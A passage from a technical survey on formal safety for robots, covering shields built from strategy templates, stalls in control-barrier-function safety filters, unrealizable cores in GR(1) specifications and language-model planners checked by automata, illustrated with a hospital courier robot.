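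A small $\gamma$ keeps the robot close to its original behaviour but lets the courier wait longest. Frequent visits to the goal may require a large $\gamma$. An operator can raise $\gamma$ when progress becomes urgent, for example when the robot's battery is low.

### Tests on simulated robots

Anand and colleagues tested this trade-off on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, running the robot for 100,000 steps on each. The robot had learned to collect reward in one region, and the shield made it keep visiting another, the goal. As $\gamma$ increased, the robot visited the goal more often and collected less reward. The effect was stronger when the two regions were far apart, because the robot spent more time travelling. At a similar level of reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often than the robot that took extra random actions.

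With STARs, the lunar lander reached the pad in 87% of runs, compared with 31% under the shield that only blocked actions. Landings on the pad took an average of 4,650 steps, down from 8,082. The shield used a 60-by-60 grid of positions and assumed that each command moved the lander by one cell. This is a crude simplification of the simulation, which has eight variables, so the theorems don't apply. The result also depended on finding a suitable $\gamma$. It suggests that even a crude model can help a robot make progress.

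The method also handled large models. Versions of a simulated kitchen with two cooks had from 68,000 to 2.2 million states. Preparing the shield for the largest versions took about an hour, but this is needed only once, before the robot starts.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee requires a known, finite graph of the robot's possible moves. If the graph shows a locked door as open, the shield will keep raising the probability of an action that achieves nothing. Each attempt also resets the counter, as if the robot had made progress. If the robot can detect the fault, the shield can exclude the action until the door opens, or mark it as unsafe if the fault is permanent.

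Even with a correct graph, the shield guarantees only that the delivery will happen eventually. The limits in the table apply to one policy when the Corridor is clear. If the medicine is needed within 30 minutes, the hospital has to add a deadline and check that the courier can meet it.

By day, delivery also depends on the assumption that the Corridor is clear again and again. If a person never leaves it, the courier can wait forever without violating the specification, because entering an occupied Corridor is not in the live group and so the shield's counter doesn't rise. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* instead changes the specification during operation when an assumption fails.

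The robot must also start in the winning region, which can shrink when an operator adds a goal. Suppose the courier has passed through a one-way door on its way to the Ward, and an operator then adds a visit to a pharmacy on the side it left. The courier can't get back, so no shield can guarantee the new goal.

Anand and colleagues argue that this is uncommon in robotics because most robots can retrace their steps. If a robot can reach every goal from every safe position, adding a goal doesn't shrink the region. The robot could do this in their grid tests with added goals, so those tests don't show what happens when it can't.

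### When the robot and its environment move at once

The courier sees whether the Corridor is clear before it moves, but people and robots often move at the same time. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to games in which both sides choose their moves simultaneously.

In one example, a robot has to enter a green area alone while a second robot moves around the same small grid. If the first robot always made the same choice in a given situation, the second could always choose the move that stops it. The first robot therefore has to choose at random between moving clockwise and anticlockwise. A live group in these templates requires the robot to give certain actions a positive probability, rather than to take one of them again and again.

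Because the robot relies on chance, it can only reach its goal almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The method handles staying safe, returning to a place repeatedly, and eventually staying in an area for good, but not the full range of specifications that STARs can enforce. It can also miss an existing solution when it combines templates for several goals.

The first robot can improve its odds by observing the second robot's moves. If the second usually turns clockwise, the first can learn this and adjust its probabilities while still following the template. Anand and colleagues tested this against an opponent with fixed habits and describe the experiment as only a proof of concept.

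## Stalling in continuous safety filters

A strategy template makes the courier keep trying to cross the Corridor, but it treats each crossing as a single move that always succeeds. A real robot has to drive several metres to cross, and a safety filter corrects its motor commands all the way. If someone has left a trolley in the Corridor, the filter can stop the robot in front of it, even though there is room to pass and the plan is correct.

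### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study machines that move according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is the command, $g(x)$ determines its effect, and $f(x)$ is the motion that happens without any command, such as drift. For $h$ to be a control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one command that satisfies

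$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at the boundary, so the condition allows $h$ to fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but not to fall at all at the boundary.

In each control cycle, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear conditions:

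$$\min_u \ \|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}.$$

The nominal command $k(x)$ comes from a controller that would reach the goal if nothing were in the way. The filter passes it on unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise picks the nearest command that does.

### A point robot and a disc

Suppose a point robot moves exactly as commanded, so that $\dot{x}=u$. It is heading for $(3,0)$, and a disc of radius 1 at the origin is in the way. Distances are in metres and times in seconds. Let

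$$k(x) = (3,0)-x, \qquad h(x)=\|x\|^2-1, \qquad \alpha(h)=h.$$

At $(-1,0)$, the nominal command $(4,0)$ points straight into the disc. There $h=0$ and $\nabla h=(-2,0)$, so the barrier condition is $-2u_1\ge 0$, which forbids inward motion. The permitted command nearest to $(4,0)$ is $(0,0)$, so the robot stalls. Sideways commands such as $(0,1)$ are also permitted, but they are farther from $(4,0)$ than $(0,0)$ is.

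The robot slows down well before this point. At $(-2,0)$, the nominal speed is 5 metres per second, but the filter allows only 0.75. Five seconds later the robot is still moving slowly forward, about a centimetre from the disc.

A sideways nudge frees it. If the robot is on the edge of the disc at an angle $\theta$ from the stall point, measured at the centre, the filter removes the inward part of the nominal command and leaves the part along the edge. This gives

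$$\dot\theta = 3\sin\theta.$$

At $\theta=0$ the robot does not move, but any other small angle grows about twentyfold in the first second. A robot that starts one centimetre off the line clears the disc in 1.9 seconds, and one that starts a thousandth of a millimetre off takes only 5 seconds. The robot stalls only if it starts on the straight line behind the disc.

In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) simulated a similar case with a disc of radius 2. Every robot reached the goal except one, which stopped on the far side of the disc. Sensor noise or a slipping wheel would probably free a real robot, though perhaps not at once. One millimetre off the line, the filtered command is only 3 millimetres per second, which may be too weak to overcome friction.

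### When a nudge doesn't help

Other obstacles and controllers make the robot slide back to the stall point. Let $D$ be the distance from that point to the goal, and $R$ the radius of the circle that best fits the obstacle's edge there. Let $s$ be the strength with which the nominal controller corrects sideways errors, relative to forward ones. A small sideways displacement $y$ then changes at the rate

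$$\dot y = \Big(\frac{D}{R} - s\Big)\,y.$$

The first term comes from the curve of the edge, which turns the forward push into sideways motion. The second comes from the controller, which pulls the robot back to the line. The stall is stable if the second term is larger.

| Case, with the goal 4 metres from the stall point | $R$ | $s$ | Rate | After a nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 | The robot gets past |
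| Oval, 2 metres deep and 6 metres wide | 9 | 1 | −0.56 | It slides back |
| Flat wall | Infinite | 1 | −1 | It slides back |
| Disc of radius 1, strong sideways correction | 1 | 6 | −2 | It slides back |

In the last case, the robot lines itself up with the centre of the disc before it arrives. Two new, unstable stall points also appear at $(-0.6, \pm 0.8)$. A robot on the edge between them slides back to $(-1,0)$.

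*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) reports a stable stall of this kind on a round obstacle. Instead of using a separate nominal controller, the program itself requires progress toward the goal. A Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, has to decrease. The program may relax this requirement subject to a penalty, but it may not relax the barrier condition. In the paper's example, $V$ weights sideways errors six times as heavily as forward ones and $D/R$ is 3, so the robot slides back. A simulated robot that started more than 4 units from the obstacle's centre still failed to reach the goal.

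Their general condition for a stable stall is

$$H_V - c\,H_h > 0,$$

where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives of $V$ and $h$, and $c$ is the ratio of their gradients at the stall point. The theorem requires this in every direction, which is stricter than necessary. The barrier already controls motion towards and away from the obstacle, so only the direction along its edge matters, and their own example meets the condition only there.

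Obstacles that would not trap a robot individually can trap it together. Suppose two discs of radius 1 overlap, with centres at $(0,0.9)$ and $(0,-0.9)$. The robot drives into the notch between them and stalls at about $(-0.44,0)$. If something pushes it along the edge of either disc, it slides back. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) gives general conditions for stalls where several boundaries meet.

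Stalling also depends on the robot's dynamics. One example from Mestres and colleagues can be read as a vehicle on a track where the speed limit falls to zero for one metre. Every point on that stretch is a stall point, whichever linear controller steers the vehicle towards the goal. They also report an obstacle with a hollow in it that creates a stable stall point for every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

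### Stalls that no tuning removes

With a single bounded obstacle in the plane, a filter of this kind always leaves at least one stall. Mestres and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many stalls, each either stable or a saddle point, then their number is odd and there is one more saddle point than stable stalls. A saddle point attracts the robot along one line and repels it everywhere else. The plain disc has one saddle point, and strong sideways correction gives it two saddle points and a stable stall.

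If the command varies smoothly with position, at least one stall is unavoidable. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, so from the starting points in between it passes on neither side and stalls.

Designers also can't remove stalls by choosing a different $\alpha$ or a different barrier function for the same safe set. Either change affects how the robot approaches the boundary, but not where it can stall.

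A filtered robot may also keep moving without reaching its goal. In a three-dimensional example by Mestres and colleagues, the robot can circle endlessly on the far side of a ball. In the plane, a linear $\alpha$ with a steep enough slope rules out such cycles. The robot can also run off to infinity. Any linear system with fewer independent commands than state variables has a safe set, bounded by a flat wall, in which this happens from some starting states under every controller. If the obstacle is bounded, a steep enough $\alpha$ prevents this.

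### Filters on walking robots

In *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025) tested a barrier filter on a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Their software turned camera images into a map of free space and computed a smooth barrier function from it about ten times a second. The four-legged robot walked to a goal from three starting points without hitting anything, and both robots avoided moving obstacles. The humanoid followed its velocity commands less accurately and briefly left the safe set, but didn't collide with anything.

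The researchers don't report any stalls in these tests, but they list stalls as a limitation of all non-predictive safety filters (those that don't plan ahead). They call these stalls "deadlocks", although the filter still has a permitted command, so a stall is closer to livelock. The tests don't show how often stalls would occur in ordinary use, since they took place in a three-by-three-metre area with motion capture tracking the robots.

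In simulation, Bahati and colleagues avoided some stalls by making the barrier function steeper at some obstacles than at others. This is consistent with the finding that a different barrier function leaves stalls in place, because changing the steepness also changed the safe set. Their simulated robot had momentum, so its safe set limited speed as well as position.

### A stall or no command at all

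At a stall, the program's solution is zero, whereas an infeasible program has no solution because no command satisfies all the conditions. A point robot among fixed obstacles can stall, but its program has a solution as long as the robot is in the safe set, because standing still satisfies every barrier condition. In their 2025 paper, Reis and colleagues list this as one of two simple cases in which a solution is certain, along with a program that has only one barrier function. Both cases assume that the motors can carry out any command.

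Moving people can make the program infeasible. Suppose the courier is in a narrow corridor and two people walk towards it at 1 metre per second, one from behind and one from ahead. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the distances they can still cover before they are too close. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the courier's forward speed $u$ must satisfy

$$1-h_1 \ \le\ u\ \le\ h_2-1.$$

When both distances are 2 metres, the filter allows any speed from −1 to 1. When both are 0.5 metres, the speed would have to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, which is impossible, so the filter cannot output a valid command even though nobody is too close yet.

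Motor limits can cause the same problem with a single barrier. If only the person behind is approaching and $h_1$ is 0.4 metres, the courier must drive forward at 0.6 metres per second or more. If its top speed is 0.5 metres per second, no command it can execute satisfies the constraint.

When the program is infeasible, the robot needs a fallback, such as a verified backup controller. A stalled robot is safe but needs another way to reach its goal. Engineers can tell the two apart in the robot's log, because the solver returns zero during a stall while the nominal command stays large, but returns no solution when the program is infeasible. If the software sends a zero command whenever the solver fails, this difference is hidden, and the robot may stand still when that is unsafe.

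### Changing the program or the controller

In 2020, Reis and colleagues proposed rotating the Lyapunov function as the robot approaches an obstacle, so that the direction of progress never points straight into it. All the robots they simulated with this method reached the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the method adds another barrier condition and assumes without proof that the enlarged program has a solution. The method also covers only a single convex obstacle.

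Changing the penalty for relaxing the progress requirement may only change where the robot gets stuck. In one example by Tan and Dimarogonas, robots stop at the boundary of the safe set when the penalty is 0.1. When it is 1 or 10, they stop inside the set, about 2.7 or 0.9 units from the goal, respectively. Their modified program starts from a nominal controller and removes all stalls inside the set and one type at the boundary. The stall behind a round obstacle is a different type and can remain.

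*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) trains the nominal controller with the filter in place. Each training round simulates 512 filtered runs, then adjusts the controller, the slope of $\alpha$ and the weights in the quadratic program to bring the robots closer to the goal. Every adjustment keeps the nominal controller stable.

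Before training with one round obstacle, some robots got stuck at a stable stall point. After training, all the robots shown reached the goal, and their paths suggest that only a single, unstable stall point remained. This is the best possible result for such an obstacle. In the worked example, reducing the sideways correction from 6 to below 4 would have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also tested five oval obstacles in a walled area. Training removed all three stable stalls, but some unstable ones remained. To save computing time, they merged all the barriers into one smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. This is safe but slightly shrinks the permitted area. Both tests used a simulated point robot and a known layout, so a trolley left in the Corridor could create a stall that the training never covered.

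### Planning a way round

Bahati and colleagues describe a navigation layer as the usual remedy: a planner that leads the robot round obstacles, for example through intermediate goals. If it gives the stalled point robot the intermediate goal $(0,2)$, the nominal command changes from $(4,0)$ to $(1,2)$. The filter reduces this command to $(0,2)$, and the robot moves sideways. From the intermediate goal, the straight line to $(3,0)$ misses the disc.

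The planner and the filter need to treat the same gaps as wide enough for the robot. If the filter keeps a larger safety margin than the planner, the planner may keep choosing a gap that the filter stops the robot from entering. The filter should therefore report a stall to the planner, which can mark the gap as closed and look for another route.

A filter that plans ahead can find a detour itself only if it plans far enough. Suppose a robot faces the middle of a thin wall 6 metres wide, with its goal 4 metres beyond. The robot must travel 3 metres to the end of the wall, where it is 5 metres from the goal, and then another metre before it is as close as when it started. If the filter scores plans by how close to the goal they end, a robot moving at 1 metre per second must plan more than four seconds ahead, or standing still will score better. Longer plans take more computing time and depend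 on less reliable predictions of where people will be.

### Robots that block each other

Two robots that meet head-on can also stall. Suppose they are heading for $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ from opposite sides and must stay 2 metres apart. If they share the avoidance equally, their relative position behaves like a point robot heading for a disc of radius 2. At the stall, $D/R$ is 4 and $s$ is 1, so in an open hall a small sideways offset grows and the robots get past each other. In a corridor too narrow for them to pass, one robot has to back out.

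A right-of-way rule can determine which robot gives way. That robot gets a temporary goal, such as a passing bay, and the other continues. Where there is room to pass, a keep-right rule is enough because it moves the robots to opposite sides.

Some right-of-way rules create new deadlocks. If four robots arrive at a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right, all four wait forever. A fixed ranking avoids this because the highest-ranked robot never waits for another. But a low-ranked robot may wait indefinitely if others keep coming, so its rank should rise while it waits. The robots that give way also need somewhere to go, so the hospital has to provide that space before it sends several courier robots into the same corridor.

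## Finding out why a task cannot be done within the rules

A planner can lead a stalled robot round a trolley, but it can't help if the specification is unrealizable. A synthesis tool, which tries to compute a controller that satisfies the specification, then reports only that no such controller exists. The courier has only a handful of rules, so a designer can work out the reason by hand. That is much harder for the student robot specifications analysed in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021), which had roughly 25 requirements each.

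To diagnose the problem, the designer first establishes whether the specification is unsatisfiable or only unrealizable, and whether the robot would end in deadlock or livelock. The designer then finds the requirements that conflict, and after that the environment's moves that cause the conflict.

### GR(1), the usual language for robot tasks

Checking whether a formula in full LTL is realizable can take time that grows doubly exponentially with its length. Most robot tools therefore use a fragment called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), in which every specification has the form

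$$(\varphi_e^i \wedge \varphi_e^t \wedge \varphi_e^g) \rightarrow (\varphi_s^i \wedge \varphi_s^t \wedge \varphi_s^g).$$

The left side holds the assumptions about the environment ($e$), and the right side holds the requirements on the robot, or system ($s$). Each side has initial conditions ($i$), safety rules that may link one step to the next ($t$), and liveness conditions ($g$) of the form $GF\,B$, which require $B$ to be true again and again. The courier's goal $F\,\mathit{ward}$ doesn't have this form, but $GF\,\mathit{ward}$ can replace it because the courier can stay at the Ward once it arrives. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain that roboticists use GR(1) because it covers many robot tasks and requires fairly little computation. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* also uses GR(1), for shields.

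The cost is low because the goals only have to recur. The robot can pursue them in rotation, and the solver can work backwards from each in turn. Raman and Kress-Gazit give the time for one realizability check as at most proportional to

$$(m\,n\,\Sigma)^3,$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of liveness conditions for the environment and the robot, and $\Sigma$ is the number of states. This is manageable for small models, but every new yes-or-no sensor doubles $\Sigma$ and so raises the limit eightfold.

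Because of the arrow in the formula, a run also satisfies the specification if an assumption fails, so a controller can satisfy it by making one fail. Suppose the hospital specification includes the assumption that the Ward door keeps opening, but the courier can hold the door shut by parking against it. The tool may then report the delivery task as realizable although the medicine never arrives. Meng and colleagues mention a variant called cooperative synthesis, whose controllers don't try to violate the assumptions.

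### Four kinds of failure

Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification "unsynthesizable" if no controller can meet it, and sort such specifications into four classes.

| Class | Robot example from their paper | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable, deadlock | It starts in the kitchen and must never be in the kitchen | It starts at the Dock and must never be at the Dock |
| Unsatisfiable, livelock | It must patrol a room that it can reach only through a forbidden hall | It may take medicine into neither the Corridor nor the Passage |
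| Unrealizable, deadlock | On sensing a person it must stay where it is, but also must not be in region 5, and a person appears while it is there | It must leave the Dock within three steps, and a person stays in the Corridor |
| Unrealizable, livelock | It must cross region 5 to reach its goal, but never while it senses a person, and it always senses one | It has no deadline, and a person never leaves the Corridor |

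Two checks are enough to classify the failure. In one, the designer lets the robot also choose the environment's moves, within the assumptions. If the robot still fails, the specification is unsatisfiable. In the other, the designer drops all the goals. If the safety rules alone are still impossible to meet, the failure is a deadlock. Otherwise, it is a livelock.

The class of failure rules out some remedies. Adding assumptions about people can't fix an unsatisfiable specification, so the hospital would have to change the robot's requirements, the robot or the building. Dropping the delivery goal can't fix a deadlock, because the safety rules conflict even without that goal.

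### Removing one requirement at a time

An unrealizable core can be found by trial removal:

1. Start with all the requirements on the robot.
2. Remove one and check whether the rest are realizable.
3. If they are, put it back. If they aren't, leave it out for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every requirement has had its turn. Those that remain form a core.

Suppose the courier has the weaker corridor rule, the passage rule, the delivery goal and a rule to keep its camera on. No assumption limits how long a person may stay in the Corridor.

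| Requirement removed | What the courier could then do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor rule | Cross while the person is there | Realizable, so put it back |
| Passage rule | Take the Passage | Realizable, so put it back |
| Delivery goal | Wait at the Dock | Realizable, so put it back |
| Camera rule | Nothing that helps | Still unrealizable, so leave it out |

The core consists of the first three requirements. In the counterstrategy, a person enters the Corridor before the courier's first move and never leaves. If the hospital adds the assumption that the Corridor is clear infinitely often, it rules out this counterstrategy, and the courier can deliver.

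A single pass is enough because adding requirements never makes an unrealizable specification realizable. The algorithm puts a rule back if the other remaining rules are realizable without it. It may later remove some of those others, but the smaller set is still realizable, so removing the rule from the final core would still restore realizability.

For livelock, Raman and Kress-Gazit use an earlier analysis to identify one goal the robot can't reach, so their algorithm needs to test only the safety rules. They prove that the algorithm always finds a core, but it needs one realizability check for each rule, which becomes slow when there are many rules or states.

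### Faster cores from a SAT solver

Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore first try a method that takes less computation. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. If there are none, the solver can return a minimal set of clauses that contradict each other, and the tool traces these back to sentences in the specification.

For an unrealizable deadlock, the formula only needs to cover one step. The tool takes a state where the counterstrategy leaves the robot stuck, fixes the environment's next move, and uses the solver to find the rules that exclude every move the robot could make in response.

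Livelock needs a longer formula, which copies the rules for $d$ steps and requires the robot to be at its goal at the end. For the courier, with a person always in the Corridor, it would be

$$\mathit{dock}_0 \wedge \mathit{ward}_d \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{d-1} \big(\mathit{map}_i \wedge \mathit{rules}_i \wedge \mathit{person}_i\big),$$

where $\mathit{map}_i$ allows only moves between neighbouring places. If $d=1$, the solver blames the map alone, because the Ward is two moves from the Dock. That is true but useless. From $d=2$ on, it also needs the corridor and passage rules to reach a contradiction. In one of Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples, a hallway with a goal at the far end, the result was meaningful only from nine steps on. They know of no efficient way to find the shortest adequate length, and used 15 steps for most examples.

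The livelock method also works only if the environment can win with a fixed sequence of moves, like the person who never leaves. If the environment has to react to the robot to win, the tool goes back to removing rules one at a time.

Two longer examples take place in a house. In the deadlock example, a robot on the porch has to stay there and radio for help if it senses a person, but it may be on the porch only while carrying a hazardous item. If a person appears and there is no such item, the robot has no legal move. In the livelock example, the robot has to get from the deck to the porch, keeping out of the kitchen when it senses a person and out of the living room when it senses a fire. The two never occur together, but the environment can still block the robot by alternating between them. In both cases, the new version of the tool highlighted only the rules that caused the failure, whereas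 an older version had highlighted every safety rule.

Most calls to the SAT solver took less than a millisecond on an ordinary laptop, but one small change to a specification raised the time to about a minute per call. The researchers wrote all the example specifications themselves, all of them short, and left a systematic comparison of the two methods to later work.

### Playing against the counterstrategy

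A core contains the conflicting requirements but doesn't show how the conflict unfolds. Raman and Kress-Gazit's tool shows this by letting the user play the robot against the counterstrategy. At each step, it displays the current goal and what the environment has done, and the user chooses a move. If the move is illegal, the tool shows the rule that forbids it. In one example, the robot has to follow a person everywhere and stay out of the kitchen. When the person walks into the kitchen and the user tries to follow, the tool displays the rule against entering it.

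A user playing the courier would try the Corridor and see the corridor rule, try the Passage and see the passage rule, then wait and find the person still there. Playing the game makes it easier to understand why the courier is stuck. The computed counterstrategy proves that the task cannot be done within the rules, because it covers every possible reply by the courier. Losing the game many times would not prove this, since a better player might have won.

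Counterstrategies can be too large to read, since they may include a different response to everything the robot does. *Spectra* (2019) describes a language and toolset for GR(1) that can present a counterstrategy as text, as an interactive simulation, or in a condensed form with notes on how the environment forces the failure. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) points out that a few of the environment's input sequences are often enough to show that a specification is unrealizable, so a tool can omit the rest.

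### Specifications with many cores

Later algorithms find cores faster and can find all of them. A common method, delta debugging, removes requirements in large groups and tries smaller groups only when that fails. Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore applies it to the goals first, then to the safety rules, and deals with the initial conditions last. If the safety rules conflict by themselves, it discards all the goals at once. This order saves time because a realizability check usually runs much faster with fewer goals.

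They tested it on 40 unrealizable specifications from two university classes in which third-year students programmed Lego robots. The table compares running times for the 26 specifications from the later class.

| Time with delta debugging alone | QuickCore's time, as a share of it |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 seconds | 138% |
| 0.1 to 1 second | 37% |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 54% |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 6% |
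| More than 100 seconds | 1.5% |

QuickCore was slower only where both methods were almost instantaneous. The speedup was smaller on a set of artificially enlarged hardware specifications, where the slowest cases still took about 20% of the original time.

The cores averaged about five requirements, down from 25. But 28 of the 40 specifications had more than one core, nine had at least ten, and four had at least 100, so a designer who resolves one conflict may face another.

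If the hospital restores the three-step deadline for leaving the Dock, the courier's task has a second core. The corridor and passage rules then conflict with the delivery goal, and separately with the deadline. The removal algorithm finds only one of these cores, and the order of removal determines which. If it finds the core with the delivery goal, the hospital might add the assumption that the Corridor is clear infinitely often. This resolves that conflict but not the one with the deadline.

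Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, finds every core. It computes one core, removes each of its members in turn from the full specification, and searches again whenever the remaining specification is still unrealizable. Within ten minutes, it found all the cores of 36 of the 40 student specifications, while a simple exhaustive search did so for fewer than half. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case.

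Designers may not need the full list of cores. Changing a single requirement can fix the specification only if that requirement is in every core, and Punch finds these shared requirements early. In one example, a lift serves three floors, may not go up unless someone has pressed a button, and must visit every floor repeatedly. The specification has six cores, and only the ban on going up without a request is in all of them. Dropping the rule that the lift starts on the first floor would remove only the two cores that contain it. For the courier with a deadline, the shared requirements are the corridor and passage rules, so cancelling the delivery would not be enough.

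### When the shield's own rules conflict

The check that Kim and colleagues run before deployment can show that no proper shield exists, but the designer still has to find out why. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a short series of environment moves that defeats every possible shield. Their method handles rules about numbers, such as distances and speeds.

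In a small example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the shield answers with a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1. If $x$ is 2 or more, the current $y$ must be below $x$. The environment plays 1 and then 2. At the second step, $y$ must be above 1 and below 2, and no whole number is. To find such a sequence, the program copies the rules $\varphi$ for a fixed number of steps and asks a solver whether

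$$\exists x_0, x_1\ \forall y_0, y_1:\ \neg(\varphi_0 \wedge \varphi_1).$$

This is true if some fixed pair of moves leads to a breach whatever the shield does. If the program finds no such pair, it tries more steps.

Such an "unconditional" explanation is easy to read, but many specifications are unrealizable only when the environment can react to the shield. A "conditional" explanation lets each environment move depend on the shield's earlier outputs. For safety rules, a search for conditional explanations that covers enough steps finds a counterstrategy whenever the specification is unrealizable, but it is far slower. In tests on industrial specifications, the faster of two methods searched 100 steps for unconditional explanations in 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. Searching only ten steps for conditional explanations took about six minutes to an hour and a half.

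Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone in wind. An unconditional explanation shows gusts so strong that the drone crashes whatever it does. A conditional one shows a wind that lets the drone recover and then pushes it the opposite way. The conditional explanation may reveal a fault in the model, since real wind is unlikely to reverse at every step, and the designer can then restrict the modeled wind. They also suggest that people find explanations clearer when they are short and involve few reactions, but their experiments measured only running time and did not test this.

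### Language models and solvers

Many recent planners use a language model to write the specification, often in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and clock time. For example, an STL rule can require a drone to arrive within 30 seconds. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) argues that a language model correcting its own mission, like a human engineer, needs more than a bare report of failure. Existing STL tools already extract an "irreducible infeasible set", the optimisation solver's counterpart of a core. These solvers usually look for one workable path without modelling an opponent, so an infeasible mission is closer to an unsatisfiable specification than to an unrealizable one.

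Systems that combine a language model with a formal tool use the formal tool for the steps that must be correct. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) uses a solver to find the infeasible requirements. The language model chooses only whether to relax each requirement's timing or another aspect, such as a distance, and the solver calculates by how much.

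INPROVF uses a language model to help robots whose environment assumptions fail during a task. In one example, a factory robot is carrying a full cup toward an area that empty cups may not enter. The cup suddenly becomes empty, although the specification assumes that this happens only on a table. The language model describes the situation in ordinary language and proposes new skills, such as turning back. A program then checks whether the specification is realizable with those skills. If it isn't, the program analyses the counterstrategy and returns the result in plain language, and the model tries again.

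Meng and colleagues demonstrate the method on 12 such violations. A bad proposal wastes time but can't pass the check, as long as the robot can carry out the proposed skill as described. The check doesn't cover the model's description of how the controller behaves. Meng and colleagues found this description relatively difficult for language models to write and added a worked example to the prompt.

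*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) uses ChatGPT-4o to translate an operator's instructions into STL. A separate program splits the formula into parts and reports any infeasible part to the operator. The researchers tested this diagnosis by deliberately making a feasible mission infeasible, which shows whether the program can find an error whose location is already known. A stronger test would use requirements that are each feasible alone but conflict when combined, as in the courier's core.

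### Correct diagnoses that mislead

Every requirement in a core is needed for the conflict, but a person might prefer to change something else. For the courier, the best remedy might be to ask staff not to stand in the Corridor. The core doesn't include that option because Raman and Kress-Gazit's method takes the environment assumptions as fixed. A third route might also help, but the courier's core takes the map as fixed too. Choosing among such repairs is a separate problem. Maoz and Shalom acknowledge that they didn't test whether engineers find cores useful.

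Engineers often define helper variables, such as a counter for the steps since the last delivery, and the conflict may depend on how a variable starts or changes. Some tools ignore these definitions, and Maoz and Shalom show that such tools can omit part of the core or even report an empty one. Their own version includes the definitions.

Even a correct core depends on a formula that may not express what the operator meant. In the ChatGPT-4o example, the operator told the robot not to enter region $t_1$ before reaching $g_1$. The language model wrote

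$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\neg t_1\ U_{[0,T]}\ g_1\big).$$

The part in brackets expresses the instruction, but the "always" in front applies it again at every moment, even after the robot has been to $g_1$. A robot in $t_1$ therefore breaks the rule unless it is also in $g_1$ at that moment, so if the regions don't overlap, the robot must stay out of $t_1$ for the whole mission. If a later task led through $t_1$, a solver could correctly identify this ban as the cause of the failure, even though nobody had asked for it.

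The model of the robot can also be wrong. DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, describe a robot that has to visit two rooms separated by a door. It must avoid the door when it is closed, but the door never stays closed forever. The task is realizable on a map of rooms, so a diagnosis based on the map would find nothing wrong. But a real robot has momentum and may not be able to stop if the door closes just ahead of it. DeCastro and colleagues check the specification against a model of the robot's motion and add the assumption that the door doesn't close while the robot is within a metre of it. A courier that stalls in front of a trolley is a similar case, because its specification is realizable and so has no unrealizable core.

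A motion model can also create conflicts that don't exist in reality. DeCastro and colleagues divide positions and commands into a grid, treat any uncertainty about where the robot ends up as an opponent's move, and enlarge the regions the robot must avoid. As with a shield's coarse map, this can make a passable doorway look blocked. The core would then include the rule against touching the walls, even though a finer grid would resolve the conflict.

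## Blocking, feedback and replanning with language-model planners

A robot can also get stuck on a task that is possible within the rules, because its planner keeps proposing actions that break one of them. The remedy is to change the plan while keeping the goal and the rules. This matters most when the planner is a large language model, a program that is trained on text and turns an instruction such as "take the medicine to the Ward" into a list of actions. Such a planner can handle instructions nobody anticipated, but it doesn't follow rules reliably.

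Many of these systems therefore run a loop:

1. The language model proposes an action.
2. An automaton checks it. The automaton is a diagram of states that a program builds from the LTL rules, and its current state records what the rules still demand or forbid.
3. If the action passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, the program blocks it and adds the reason to the model's input.
4. The model proposes another action.

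Suppose the courier is at the Dock under the weaker corridor rule and the passage rule, and the Corridor is clear. The model proposes the Passage. The program blocks this action and returns the message that the courier may not enter the Passage while carrying medicine. The model then proposes the Corridor, and the courier delivers the medicine. A shield that always replaces a blocked action with "wait" could have left the courier at the Dock.

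### Why a blocked action comes back

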